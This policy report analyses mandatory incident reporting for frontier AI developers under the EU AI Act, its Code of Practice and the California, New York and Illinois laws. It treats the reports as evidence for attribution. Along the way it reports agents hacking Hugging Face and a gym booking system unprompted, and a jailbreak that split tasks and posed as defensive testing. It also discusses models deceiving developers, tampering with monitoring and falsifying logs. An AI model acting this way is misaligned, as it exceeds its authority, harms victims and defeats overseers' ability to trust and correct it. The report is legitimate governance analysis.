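# Mandatory incident reporting by frontier AI developers as a source of evidence for governments

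## Why would a government need incident reports from AI developers?

Mandatory incident reporting is a legal duty to tell a public authority when something has gone seriously wrong. Aviation and cybersecurity already have such systems. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois now require it of frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In California the reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), and in the EU they go to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission.

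A government might want these reports to help with attribution, which means working out who or what was responsible for an incident. Suppose a national cybersecurity agency learns that an intruder has spent a week inside a hospital's computers. The intruder could be a criminal after money, a foreign intelligence service, or an AI agent (a system that pursues a task by itself, running code and browsing the web) that broke in without being told to. The agency cannot tell which from the hospital's servers alone, because criminals and spies use AI agents too.

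How a government should respond to an incident depends on who or what caused it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise at RAND, an American research organisation, in which participants played the president's senior national security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who had launched it. The players said that an attack by China would be an act of war, and that the United States should move to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the players wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks before the agent spread. A few measures, such as hardening the defences of critical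 infrastructure, made sense whoever was responsible, but the rest depended on identifying the attacker. To do that, the players expected to need information from the private owners of the affected networks, and perhaps the expertise of AI companies.

An exercise like this is weak evidence about how a real crisis would go. The designers deliberately withheld the culprit's identity, so the players were bound to ask for it, and about two thirds of the fifty participants were analysts with no listed government role. But the three responses would be just as hard to combine whoever took part. The security writer Bruce Schneier made a similar point about a real case. In July 2026, an agent running on OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Schneier (2026) wrote in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* that the same breach would have been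 an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company.

People may be behind an attack even when an AI carries it out automatically. In November 2026 Google's threat intelligence group described what it called the first fully automated AI cyberattack and attributed it to Russian-speaking hackers (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), which deals with cyber operations between states, splits attribution into separate questions: whose system acted, who deployed it, and who commanded the deployment. Answering one does not settle the others. An investigator may establish that a particular company's model carried out every step of an intrusion and still not know whether a customer, a government or nobody had asked for it.

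### What the developer holds

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that the evidence needed to answer these questions is split between the victim and the company that hosts the model. The victim sees the harmful actions, the accounts they came from and the network traffic, but none of these identifies the customer or the company whose model ran the agent. The hosting company can log each request and answer, along with the time, session and customer account, but it does not see what the agent then does in the outside world. Hugging Face was the victim of such an incident in July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it could describe thousands of the agent's actions but could not identify the model. It guessed that someone had either bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used a freely downloadable model. OpenAI (2026) revealed five days later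 that both guesses were wrong.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, examined what information an investigator would want and found that developers and the firms that deploy their models hold much of it. Prompts can show whether a person asked for the harmful act. If nobody did, reasoning traces, the text that a model writes while working through a problem, can show how it arrived at the act. Account and session records can help identify the customer. The developer also knows which version of the model was running, what had recently changed in it, and the settings of any internal test, including whether staff had switched off safeguards. It may also have unreleased models, whose behaviour outsiders could not recognise because they have never used them.

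These records can be misleading or incomplete. Ezell and colleagues caution that a reasoning trace does not always reflect how the model reached its output. Developers also delete logs. At the time of their paper, Anthropic kept prompts and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and if they run it on their own machines, the developer has no log to hand over.

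Police can get company records with a court order and no reporting law, but only if they know which company to name. A government that does not know whose model acted does not know which company to ask, and if the model is unreleased it may not know that there is anything to ask about. A developer's report provides this information. Chocron and colleagues write that, for a single incident, investigators can already combine platform records, financial trails and legal process to reach the responsible operator, but they doubt that this can keep up with large numbers of fast-moving agents. Public information is a poor substitute for a developer's report. In *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) spent 48 hours tracing the activity of other OpenAI agents from public data alone. Because some of the records were gone, they could not rule out that the agents had reached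 sensitive material.

### The basic terms

"Incident" has no agreed definition. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count any event that caused real harm or could have done so. For example, an AI coding tool deleting a company's code would count. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, requires actual harm and calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm a "hazard".

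A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Euronews described one in *Rogue AI agents tried and failed to hack US and Canadian government* (2026), in which the agents targeted government websites. Laws differ on whether they cover near misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that the EU's "serious incident" requires harm to have already happened, while California's "critical safety incident" also includes one kind of event that has not yet hurt anyone, a model deceiving its own developer.

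Autonomous behaviour is harmful action by an AI system that no person instructed it to take. CybersecAsia reports that a Melbourne man asked an agent to book him into a popular gym class. Without being told to, the agent exploited a weakness in how the booking system checked its users and reserved places months before the gym meant to offer them.

Misuse is harmful action that a person directs an AI system to take or help with. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how a group that Anthropic judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to attack roughly thirty organisations. The AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six decisions per campaign. This was still misuse because people chose the targets and built the system that attacked them, so the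 AI's share of the work is a poor test of who was responsible. Prompts can also be misleading. The attackers split the job into small, innocent-looking tasks and told the model that it was helping with defensive testing.

Some cases don't fit neatly into either category. For example, a stranger can hide instructions in a web page that cause someone else's agent to send out private data when it reads them. Chocron and colleagues class this as unintentional harm because the agent's owner meant no harm, even though the stranger clearly directed the act.

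Internal use is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, including tests before release. The Hugging Face breach began during internal use, when OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability. One of those models was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

### Learning about risk and explaining one event

Governments can use incident reports as evidence in two ways. A regulator can pool many reports to learn which failures recur and which safeguards do not hold. These reports can be short, arrive late and omit names, as long as they are similar enough to compare. An agency trying to attribute a single event, by contrast, needs the logs and accounts for that event within days. A regulator could conclude from a hundred brief reports of agents escaping their test environments that containment is poor, but those reports would be almost useless to an agency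 trying to find out who was inside a hospital's computers last week.

Wei and Heim make a related distinction between safety learning and accountability. They studied nine American industries, from nuclear power to pesticides, and concluded that few reporting systems serve both goals because the goals call for opposite designs: people who expect a fine will not volunteer a report. Attribution differs somewhat from accountability, since a government may want to know whether a foreign state was behind an attack without wanting to punish the company whose model was used. But a developer that attributes an attack to its own model is making an admission, so it will still be reluctant to report.

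California's law grew out of work on the first purpose. In September 2024, the month he vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, Governor Gavin Newsom asked three academics to lead a study of how the state should govern the technology. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), has a chapter on "adverse event reporting", a term from medicine, where regulators collect reports of harm from drugs and vaccines already in use. The chapter builds on a federal advisory committee's 2023 recommendation to do the same for AI. Its main argument is that no safety policy prevents every bad outcome, so governments need a way to find out what goes wrong after release.

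Bommasani and colleagues expected incident reporting to have four benefits. It would reveal harms that nobody had thought to list, prompt companies to fix problems before they became expensive, help government and industry coordinate, and cost less than most regulation, since a company has to report only when something happens. They also noted that reportable events are hard to define, investigations are expensive, and incidents tend to be underreported. They advised starting with a tightly defined set of harms, widening it with experience, and adding voluntary reports from users. A narrow list makes reports more consistent, but it is poorly suited to finding harms that nobody foresaw, which was the first expected benefit. The chapter's aims for the pooled information are to warn users, inform later regulation and develop good practice, and do not include identifying who was behind a particular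 attack.

SB 53, the California law that followed in September 2025, credits the report in its opening findings, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces. The findings describe incident reporting as a way to monitor AI's effects after release. One adds that prompt reports should let the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" when a model develops capabilities that may threaten the public. That purpose is closer to emergency response than to research, but it concerns what a model can do. The law requires only four items in a report: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain statement of what happened, and whether the event was associated with internal use. Only the last addresses any part of the attribution question, since a yes means the developer itself was using the model.

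### Six steps from event to evidence

For a report to help a government, the developer must detect the event, classify it as something the law covers, and report it. The authority must then assess the report and pass it to a body that can use it, and that body must act on it. If any step fails, the reporting duty contributes nothing, though the government may still hear of the event from a victim or a journalist. If each step worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, only about 53 per cent of events would pass all six (0.9 to the sixth power).

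There is reason to worry about all six. On detection, iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said that OpenAI did not notice its agent's intrusion until well after Hugging Face had contained it. Relying on automatic alarms is not safe either. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not monitoring software, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents. Classification is left to the developer, which has to decide, for example, whether a failed break-in meets a legal definition written around deaths and damage. Reporting can fail even where it is legally required. Bommasani and colleagues point to the low rates at which adverse reactions to vaccines are reported to the authorities.

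The remaining steps depend on governments. Assessing reports takes staff and money. The California Report cites an estimate that administering and reviewing mandatory reports of cyber incidents would cost the federal cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years. In California, SB 53 allows but does not require Cal OES and the attorney general to send reports to the federal government, even though a state emergency office would not decide how to respond to a foreign attack. Finally, responding requires a plan. The players in the RAND exercise wanted a way to identify, track and shut down compromised systems, but they thought the United States had neither developed one nor built the means to carry it out.

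## What must developers report under the EU AI Act, and how soon?

The EU's reporting duty for the most capable AI models is in Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. It applies to providers, meaning companies that develop a model, or have one developed, and put it on the market under their own name. Providers must "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible measures to correct them (text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*). The reports go to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to the national authorities that apply the Act in each member state.

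The duty covers only general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. A company that builds a chatbot on someone else's large model ordinarily has no duty under this article, even if the harm occurs through the chatbot.

Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act requires developers to report incidents "without undue delay." Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, note that the article sets no fixed period, although developers can be fined for breaching it. The specific deadlines come from a voluntary code, which also supplies nearly all the detail about what a report must contain.

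### What counts as a serious incident

A serious incident, under Article 3(49) of the Act, is an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that causes one of four kinds of harm, whether directly or indirectly. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists them:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
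- serious harm to property or the environment

In each case the harm must already have happened, so an agent that breaks into a power station's control network and leaves without changing anything has not disrupted the station. The word "irreversible" narrows the definition further, since a power cut that engineers repair within an hour may be serious without being irreversible.

Other parts of the definition are broad. "Indirectly" covers harm that occurs through a human decision, as when a doctor trusts an AI system's wrong reading of a scan and gives the wrong treatment. The clause on fundamental rights requires no physical harm or financial loss. Discrimination by a hiring tool or a leak of personal data could qualify, because EU law protects people against both.

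The definition refers to AI systems, but Article 55 binds providers of AI models, which makes the wording awkward for the companies this duty covers. A model is the trained network, and a system is the product built around it, with an interface, instructions and tools. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built around GPT models. One model may run inside thousands of systems, most of them built by other companies.

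A developer may therefore have to report incidents in products that it did not build and cannot observe. There may also be a gap in what must be reported, because something can go wrong with a model without any system failing. If a thief copies a model's parameters from the developer's servers, the developer has lost control of a dangerous asset, but on a literal reading no AI system has had an incident or malfunctioned.

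Recital 115 of the Act supports a broader reading. Recitals are explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law that courts use to interpret its articles, but they create no duties themselves. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115*, a provider should report if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". The word "development" suggests that lawmakers had in mind events inside the company as well as failures of finished products.

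The gap is also smaller than it first appears, because a model does nothing until someone runs it with other software. The Act's definition of an AI system, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy and infer from their input how to produce outputs. An agent with access to tools in a developer's test environment seems to fit that definition, so theft of the parameters is the clearest case still in the gap. A developer might instead rely on a different exemption in Article 2(6), which excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline* (2026), a copy of the Act with its recent amendments marked. A company that also sells its models would have trouble showing that research was the sole purpose, but it could try the argument for a prototype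 it never meant to release.

Developers must therefore watch for more kinds of harm than they must report. The Act defines systemic risk to include "reasonably foreseeable" negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Developers must assess and reduce those risks before anything happens, but they must report an incident only if one of the four harms occurs.

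### What a report contains

The details are in Commitment 9 of the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025. Companies that sign the Code commit to tracking serious incidents throughout a model's life and to giving this work enough staff and money to match the severity of the incident.

Signatories first have to find the incidents. Commitment 9 requires them to look beyond their own records, at sources such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must also make it easier for users, and for companies that build on or modify the model, to report what they know to the developer or the authorities, which in practice means telling them which reporting channels exist. For their own monitoring, signatories need only "consider" a set of example methods, and Commitment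 9 does not oblige them to adopt any particular one.

Once a signatory has found an incident, it must record and report at least nine things, to the best of its knowledge:

1. when the incident began and ended, or the best estimate
2. the harm, and the person or group that suffered it
3. the chain of events that led to it, directly or indirectly
4. which model played a part
5. a description of the material that shows the model's part
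6. what the developer has done or plans to do in response
7. what, if anything, it recommends that the authorities do
8. a root cause analysis, which covers the model's outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or that someone got around
9. patterns from monitoring after release that may be connected to the incident, such as data on near misses

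The first seven items go into the initial report, and the last two can be submitted later. If a developer does not yet have some of the information, it must record what is missing. It may redact a report where other EU law requires redaction. The level of detail should match the severity of the incident.

Item 5 is only a description of the evidence, so if the AI Office wants the logs, it may have to make a request for information, which is a formal demand for documents or answers. Item 8 includes the inputs, which are often the best guide to whether a person asked for the harmful act, but the developer need not supply them in its first report.

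Near misses are covered only in item 9, and a developer must mention them only when it is already reporting a serious incident and has reason to connect them to it. Without a serious incident, no number of near misses requires a report under Commitment 9. Schwab and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison of the EU and Californian rules by Gomez and colleagues, who identified the same gap and two others. They found no way to add together related incidents that each fell below the threshold, and no way to escalate a case because its harm would be irreversible. Being unable to combine incidents could matter a great deal for models with many users. If a model helped to defraud 100,000 people of €30 each, the total would be €3 million, but perhaps no single loss would count as serious harm to property.

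### How many days a developer has

The deadline for the initial report depends on the harm. This table gives the Code's four deadlines and shows which events Article 3(49) also lists as harms.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the initial report | Listed in Article 3(49)? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or self-copying of a model's parameters | 5 days | No |
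| Death of a person | 10 days | Yes |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days | Yes |

A death has a longer deadline than a computer break-in, presumably because authorities can still contain an intrusion if they hear of it quickly.

Cybersecurity breaches are the least certain entry in the table because they have their own deadline in the Code but are not among the Act's four harms. Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definition prevails for any term the Act defines. A signatory could therefore argue that a breach that harmed no one's health, property or rights is not a serious incident, so the five-day deadline does not apply. The AI Office could reply that the deadline would then have little purpose, and that most serious breaches damage property or expose personal data. The AI Office has the better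 argument when a breach exposes patients' records, but its argument is weaker when an intruder only reads source code.

The reporting period starts when the signatory becomes aware of its *model's involvement*, not when the incident happens or when the signatory first hears of it. Suppose a hospital finds an intruder in its computers on 1 March and announces it. A developer reads the news on 3 March but has no reason to think its model took part. On 20 March it searches its logs and finds that the model carried out the attack. The five-day deadline falls on 25 March, more than three weeks after the hospital's announcement.

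The rule is reasonable, since a company cannot report a connection it does not know about, but it also gives developers a reason not to look. If a developer never searches its logs, its reporting deadline may never start. The duty to follow outside sources counters this incentive, but only for incidents that someone else has already noticed.

For every class of harm, signatories must also report when they "suspect with reasonable likelihood" that their model caused it. But the deadline runs from when they become aware of the model's involvement, so a company with a strong suspicion could say that it was not yet aware. The more natural reading is that a reasonable suspicion counts as awareness, because otherwise suspected cases would have no deadline. Commitment 9 also allows late reports in "exceptional circumstances", which it does not define.

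After the initial report, the developer must send an intermediate report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. Each one updates the earlier information and adds whatever else has become available. A final report with all nine items is due within 60 days of resolution. In the hospital example, intermediate reports would be due by 22 April and 20 May. If the developer resolved the incident on 1 June, the final report would be due by 31 July, five months after the hospital found the intruder. An intermediate report could include the root cause analysis sooner if it was ready.

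Under the Code, an incident is "resolved" once the signatory has adopted measures to remedy the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The signatory therefore largely controls when the 60 days begin. If it never resolves the incident, it must send updates every four weeks indefinitely but does not have to submit a final report. A signatory can cover several similar incidents within the reporting period in one report if it meets the deadline for the earliest.

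Signatories must keep the documentation for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later. This rule covers the information that a company gathers to comply with Commitment 9. It does not require the company to keep every customer's prompts. If a developer deletes ordinary logs after 30 days and learns of an incident on day 40, the relevant logs may already be gone.

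### Whether the Code binds anyone

Because the Code is voluntary and only the Act imposes a legal duty, a company that misses the Code's five-day deadline has not automatically broken the law. Article 55(2) of the Act allows providers to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance, so following Commitment 9 is a recognised way to show that a report came without undue delay.

That recognition has limits. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the AI Act to make it simpler to apply, confirms in its recitals that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and grant no "presumption of conformity". Where EU rules do grant this presumption, a regulator must treat a company that follows a technical standard as compliant unless someone shows otherwise. The regulation also removed the Commission's power to approve codes through a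 formal legal act. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate, and it had already assessed this Code favourably. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a page by the law firm act legal, notes that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, regard the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

A developer that has not signed the Code has the same duty under Article 55, but no agreed number of days in which to report. It can demonstrate compliance by other appropriate methods, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). If it reports a cyberattack after three weeks, the AI Office would have to show that three weeks was an undue delay. The Code's five-day deadline would be an obvious benchmark, since competitors had accepted it as workable, but the company could argue that its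 own procedure was just as good.

### The Commission's reporting form

On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a template for these reports. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* describes its fields as following the information required under Commitment 9. According to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025), the Commission wanted the template to make reports more consistent and help providers keep the commitments in the Code.

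In a report on the hospital intrusion, a developer would give the dates of the attack, describe the harm (perhaps a week of cancelled operations) and identify the hospital and its patients as the victims. Its account of the chain of events might explain that an agent had found an unpatched server, stolen a password and locked the patient records. The developer would name the model and describe the material in its possession, such as session logs and account details. It might report that it had closed the account, and recommend that the authorities warn other hospitals with the same server software. The root cause analysis would set out the prompts, the model's outputs and why the safeguards did not stop the attack. The last field would cover related patterns, such as a dozen failed attempts on other hospitals in the preceding month.

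Act legal did not find a clear field for marking a report as initial, intermediate or final, although a developer may send several reports about one incident. Without such a field, an official who opens a report with no root cause analysis would have to work out from other details whether the analysis was still coming or the developer had left it out.

The Commission has also said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Act legal compares this with the EU's data protection law, under which a company that reports a data breach does not automatically face a penalty, but adds that it is not yet clear whether the principle will hold in practice. That caution seems right, because the Commission's statement is not a promise of immunity, and the facts in a report could still lead the AI Office to investigate. Article 78 of the Act protects confidential information, which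 reduces the commercial risk of reporting but not the regulatory risk.

The reasoning behind the template also addresses deleted logs. According to act legal, the Commission recognised that early signs of an incident are often scattered and short-lived, so a company may have lost or overwritten them by the time it learns what happened. The Commission therefore considers it essential that providers track and document relevant information *before* a serious incident occurs. This goes further than the Code's five-year rule, but it is an expectation about good process and sets no minimum period for keeping ordinary logs.

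### The separate duty for high-risk systems

Article 73 of the Act also requires reports of serious incidents. The two duties are easy to confuse because both use the definition in Article 3(49). Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, which are products for sensitive uses such as hiring or border control, and AI safety components in regulated goods such as medical devices. The provider reports to the national body that polices product safety (the market surveillance authority) in the country where the incident occurred.

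The Article 73 deadlines are part of the law itself, so they apply to providers whether or not they have signed the Code. A provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. Article 73 sets no separate deadline for cybersecurity breaches. Its limits start earlier than the Code's, which run from when the provider becomes aware of the model's involvement in the incident.

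In September 2025 the European Commission (2025) issued draft guidance on Article 73 that explains terms such as "malfunctioning" and "indirectly". The guidance expressly excludes the duty on general-purpose models, so a model developer can use it to learn how the Commission reads the shared definition, but not as guidance on Article 55. The draft came with a separate form for high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Reporting Template* (2025). This form does ask for the type of report, and it asks whether the provider has reviewed its risk assessment since the incident. Under its disclaimer, submitting the form is not an admission of wrongdoing, or even a conclusion that the system failed or contributed to the incident.

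The Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, changed the arrangements for high-risk systems but left Article 55 unchanged. It affects frontier developers that also sell finished products, because it makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. If such a system is high-risk, its provider now reports serious incidents to the AI Office instead of to a national authority. The AI Office must promptly pass the relevant information to the authority of the country where the provider or its legal representative is based, which may not be the country where people were hurt. After an incident in France, for instance, a company with its legal representative in Ireland would report to the AI Office, which would have to inform the Irish authority.

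The Omnibus also postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Article 73 is in another chapter, and the postponement does not mention it. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* therefore treats the reporting duty as applying since 2 August 2026 to AI in certain regulated products. But the postponed sections include Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. A provider could argue that no system is legally high-risk until Article 6 applies, so Article 73 does not yet cover any. This argument would not remove a frontier developer's Article 55 duty for its models, because that duty does not depend on the high-risk category.

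### Fines and the start of enforcement

Article 101 of the Act allows the Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros, the maximum fine would be 600 million euros. The Commission can impose such a fine for failing to report a serious incident, or for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request.

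To fine a provider, the Commission must find that it acted intentionally or negligently. A developer that never searches its logs may never become aware of its model's involvement in an incident, in which case the Code's deadline never starts. The Commission could still call the developer negligent if it ignored obvious warnings. A fine would be hard to justify if the developer monitored its models carefully and still missed the incident. When setting the amount, the Commission must also take into account a company's commitments under a code of practice, which gives signing one some legal value.

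Article 101 still sets the rules on fines for providers of models. The Digital Omnibus added Article 75c, which allows the AI Office to impose daily payments of up to 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover on companies that, for example, refuse an inspection. Those payments concern AI systems under the AI Office's supervision, rather than models.

The duty to report has applied since 2 August 2025 to models released from that date, while providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's enforcement powers, including requests for information, access to models and recalls, began only on 2 August 2026. In the year before that, a developer that did not report a serious incident could be breaking the law, but the Commission could not demand its records under the Act or fine it.

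## What must developers report in California, New York and Illinois, and how soon?

Three American states have passed reporting laws. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, effective 1 January 2026, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) reported. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027, so California's law was the only one of the three in force throughout 2026.

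New York and Illinois adopted California's main definitions almost word for word, so a developer can use one test for what counts as an incident in all three states. The laws differ mainly in how quickly the developer must report an incident and to whom.

### Who has to report

The duty to report falls on frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the one at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

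A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. But a reportable incident must concern a frontier *model*, which all three laws define as one that "was trained" with more than that number of operations. If a model does something dangerous a third of the way through its training, the developer could argue that no frontier model exists yet and so it has nothing to report.

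Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but these laws let the states fine only the large ones for failing to do so. A well-funded company that has trained a huge model but not yet sold much would have to report incidents, but could not be fined under these laws if it didn't.

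The laws also apply to developers headquartered in other states. The final text of New York's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate even partly in New York. It exempts academic research at accredited universities and the research computing consortium Empire AI. None of the three laws limits the duty to incidents inside the state, so if a model sold across the United States injured someone in Japan, its developer might have to report to all three states.

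### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The four kinds of incident are the same in AGORA's copy of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A model's "weights" are the numbers that training adjusts.

| Event | Harm that must already have happened |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them out, without authorisation | Death or bodily injury |
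| A catastrophic risk materialises | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage |
| Loss of control of a model | Death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring | None, but the behaviour must show a materially increased catastrophic risk |

A developer must report the theft of a model's weights if it results in any bodily injury, however slight. Without an injury, the developer need not report even the theft of its most capable model. A stolen model is dangerous mainly because of what the thief may do with it later, so an injury, and therefore the report, may come months after the theft.

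The figures in the second row come from the definition of catastrophic risk, which also lists causes, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. The laws don't state outright that the harm must reach those figures before a developer must report it, but an accident that injures three people would hardly mean that a risk of more than 50 casualties had materialised. Property includes intangible property, though a fall in a company's share price does not count. The harm must also arise from a single incident, so a developer need not add up thousands of small frauds, and the EU's rules have the same gap.

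None of the three laws defines "loss of control". A developer could take it to mean only a model that it can no longer shut down, while a regulator might include an agent that strayed from its task for an hour before anyone stopped it. Because the developer initially decides whether to report, its reading will usually prevail unless someone else finds out about the event.

Deception is the only one of the four that can cover a near miss. It counts only if the model deceives its developer in order to defeat the developer's controls or monitoring. Lying to a customer therefore does not count, and a model that openly uses a password it has found has arguably deceived nobody. The behaviour must also demonstrate that a catastrophe has become materially more likely, and faking a score on a chess puzzle probably does not demonstrate that.

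The clause excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Developers often build tests that tempt a model to deceive them, and without the exclusion they might have to report many of the results. The exclusion does not apply if a model tampers with its monitoring during a mathematics test, because that test was not designed to elicit deception.

### California's second definition

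SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" twice, once for the reporting duty and once for the Labor Code's whistleblower protections. The Labor Code definition is broader in two ways. It covers foundation models, meaning general-purpose models of any size, rather than only those trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also includes unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to "damage to, or loss of, property", even if nobody is injured.

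Suppose a thief used stolen weights to commit a $5 million fraud. The theft would be a critical safety incident under the Labor Code, but the developer would not have to report it to Cal OES, because the reporting duty uses a narrower definition.

The broader definition only determines which employees can qualify for protection, namely those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The law protects them if they reasonably believe that they are disclosing either a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53. An employee who told the attorney general about the $5 million fraud would be protected only if they reasonably believed the disclosure met one of those conditions, and the company's failure to report the fraud would not itself violate SB 53. Illinois uses a single definition for reporting and whistleblower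 protection. New York's final law has no whistleblower provisions.

### When the clock starts, and who is told

In California a developer must report to Cal OES within 15 days of "discovering the critical safety incident". SB 53 does not specify whether a company discovers an incident when an engineer first sees the evidence or when an investigation confirms it.

Illinois allows 72 hours, starting when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. This test is stricter because the 72 hours can start before the company has concluded that there was an incident. The report goes to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which is a single agency.

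New York also allows 72 hours, starting either when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or when it learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. The law joins the two with "or" and does not specify which applies if they fall on different days. The earlier one is the more sensible reading, because a company will almost always have grounds for a reasonable belief before it makes a formal determination. If it could wait for the determination, the other starting point would have no purpose.

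The states' deadlines for reporting the same incident can be more than two weeks apart. Suppose that at 9 a.m. on 1 March an engineer finds that a model has been falsifying the logs its monitors rely on, and a review on 5 March confirms that this meets the deception clause. If the engineer's evidence was enough for a reasonable belief, the reports to New York and Illinois are due by 9 a.m. on 4 March, before the review is complete. The report to California is due on 16 March if the incident counts as discovered when the engineer found it, or on 20 March if it counts as discovered when the review confirmed it.

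As in the EU, the reporting deadline may never start to run for a developer that does not look for incidents. The state laws have no equivalent of the EU Code's commitment to check police reports, news and social media for incidents. California and New York require large developers to publish and comply with a safety framework that covers how they identify critical safety incidents, but each company writes its own. Illinois's framework requirement begins on 1 January 2028, a year after its reporting duty.

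All three laws set a shorter deadline for emergencies. If a critical safety incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours of discovering this. The developer chooses the authority, which need not be the one that receives ordinary reports. The laws don't make clear whether telling the police also satisfies the ordinary reporting duty, so a careful company would make both reports.

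The emergency rule applies only after a critical safety incident has occurred, and three of the four kinds of incident require harm that has already happened. If a gang stole a model and announced plans to attack a water system with it the next day, the danger would be imminent, but the theft would not yet have injured anyone. On a literal reading, none of the three laws would require the developer to warn the authorities.

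New York's reports go to a new office, DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), which the law places in the Department of Financial Services. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported the office's first full-time appointment in September 2026, a little over three months before reports could begin to arrive. The office had opened registration for large developers by mid-November, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026). The attorney general's enforcement unit, announced on 17 November, is separate.

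Registration could be useful in its own right. New York and Illinois, but not California, require every large developer to give the state a main contact and two backups. The main contact must also receive inquiries from other government bodies. An agency trying to identify an intruder may find it more useful to know whom to call than to receive a written report three days later.

### What a report contains

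California and New York require the reporting form to have four fields:

1. the date of the incident
2. the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
3. a short, plain description of what happened
4. whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

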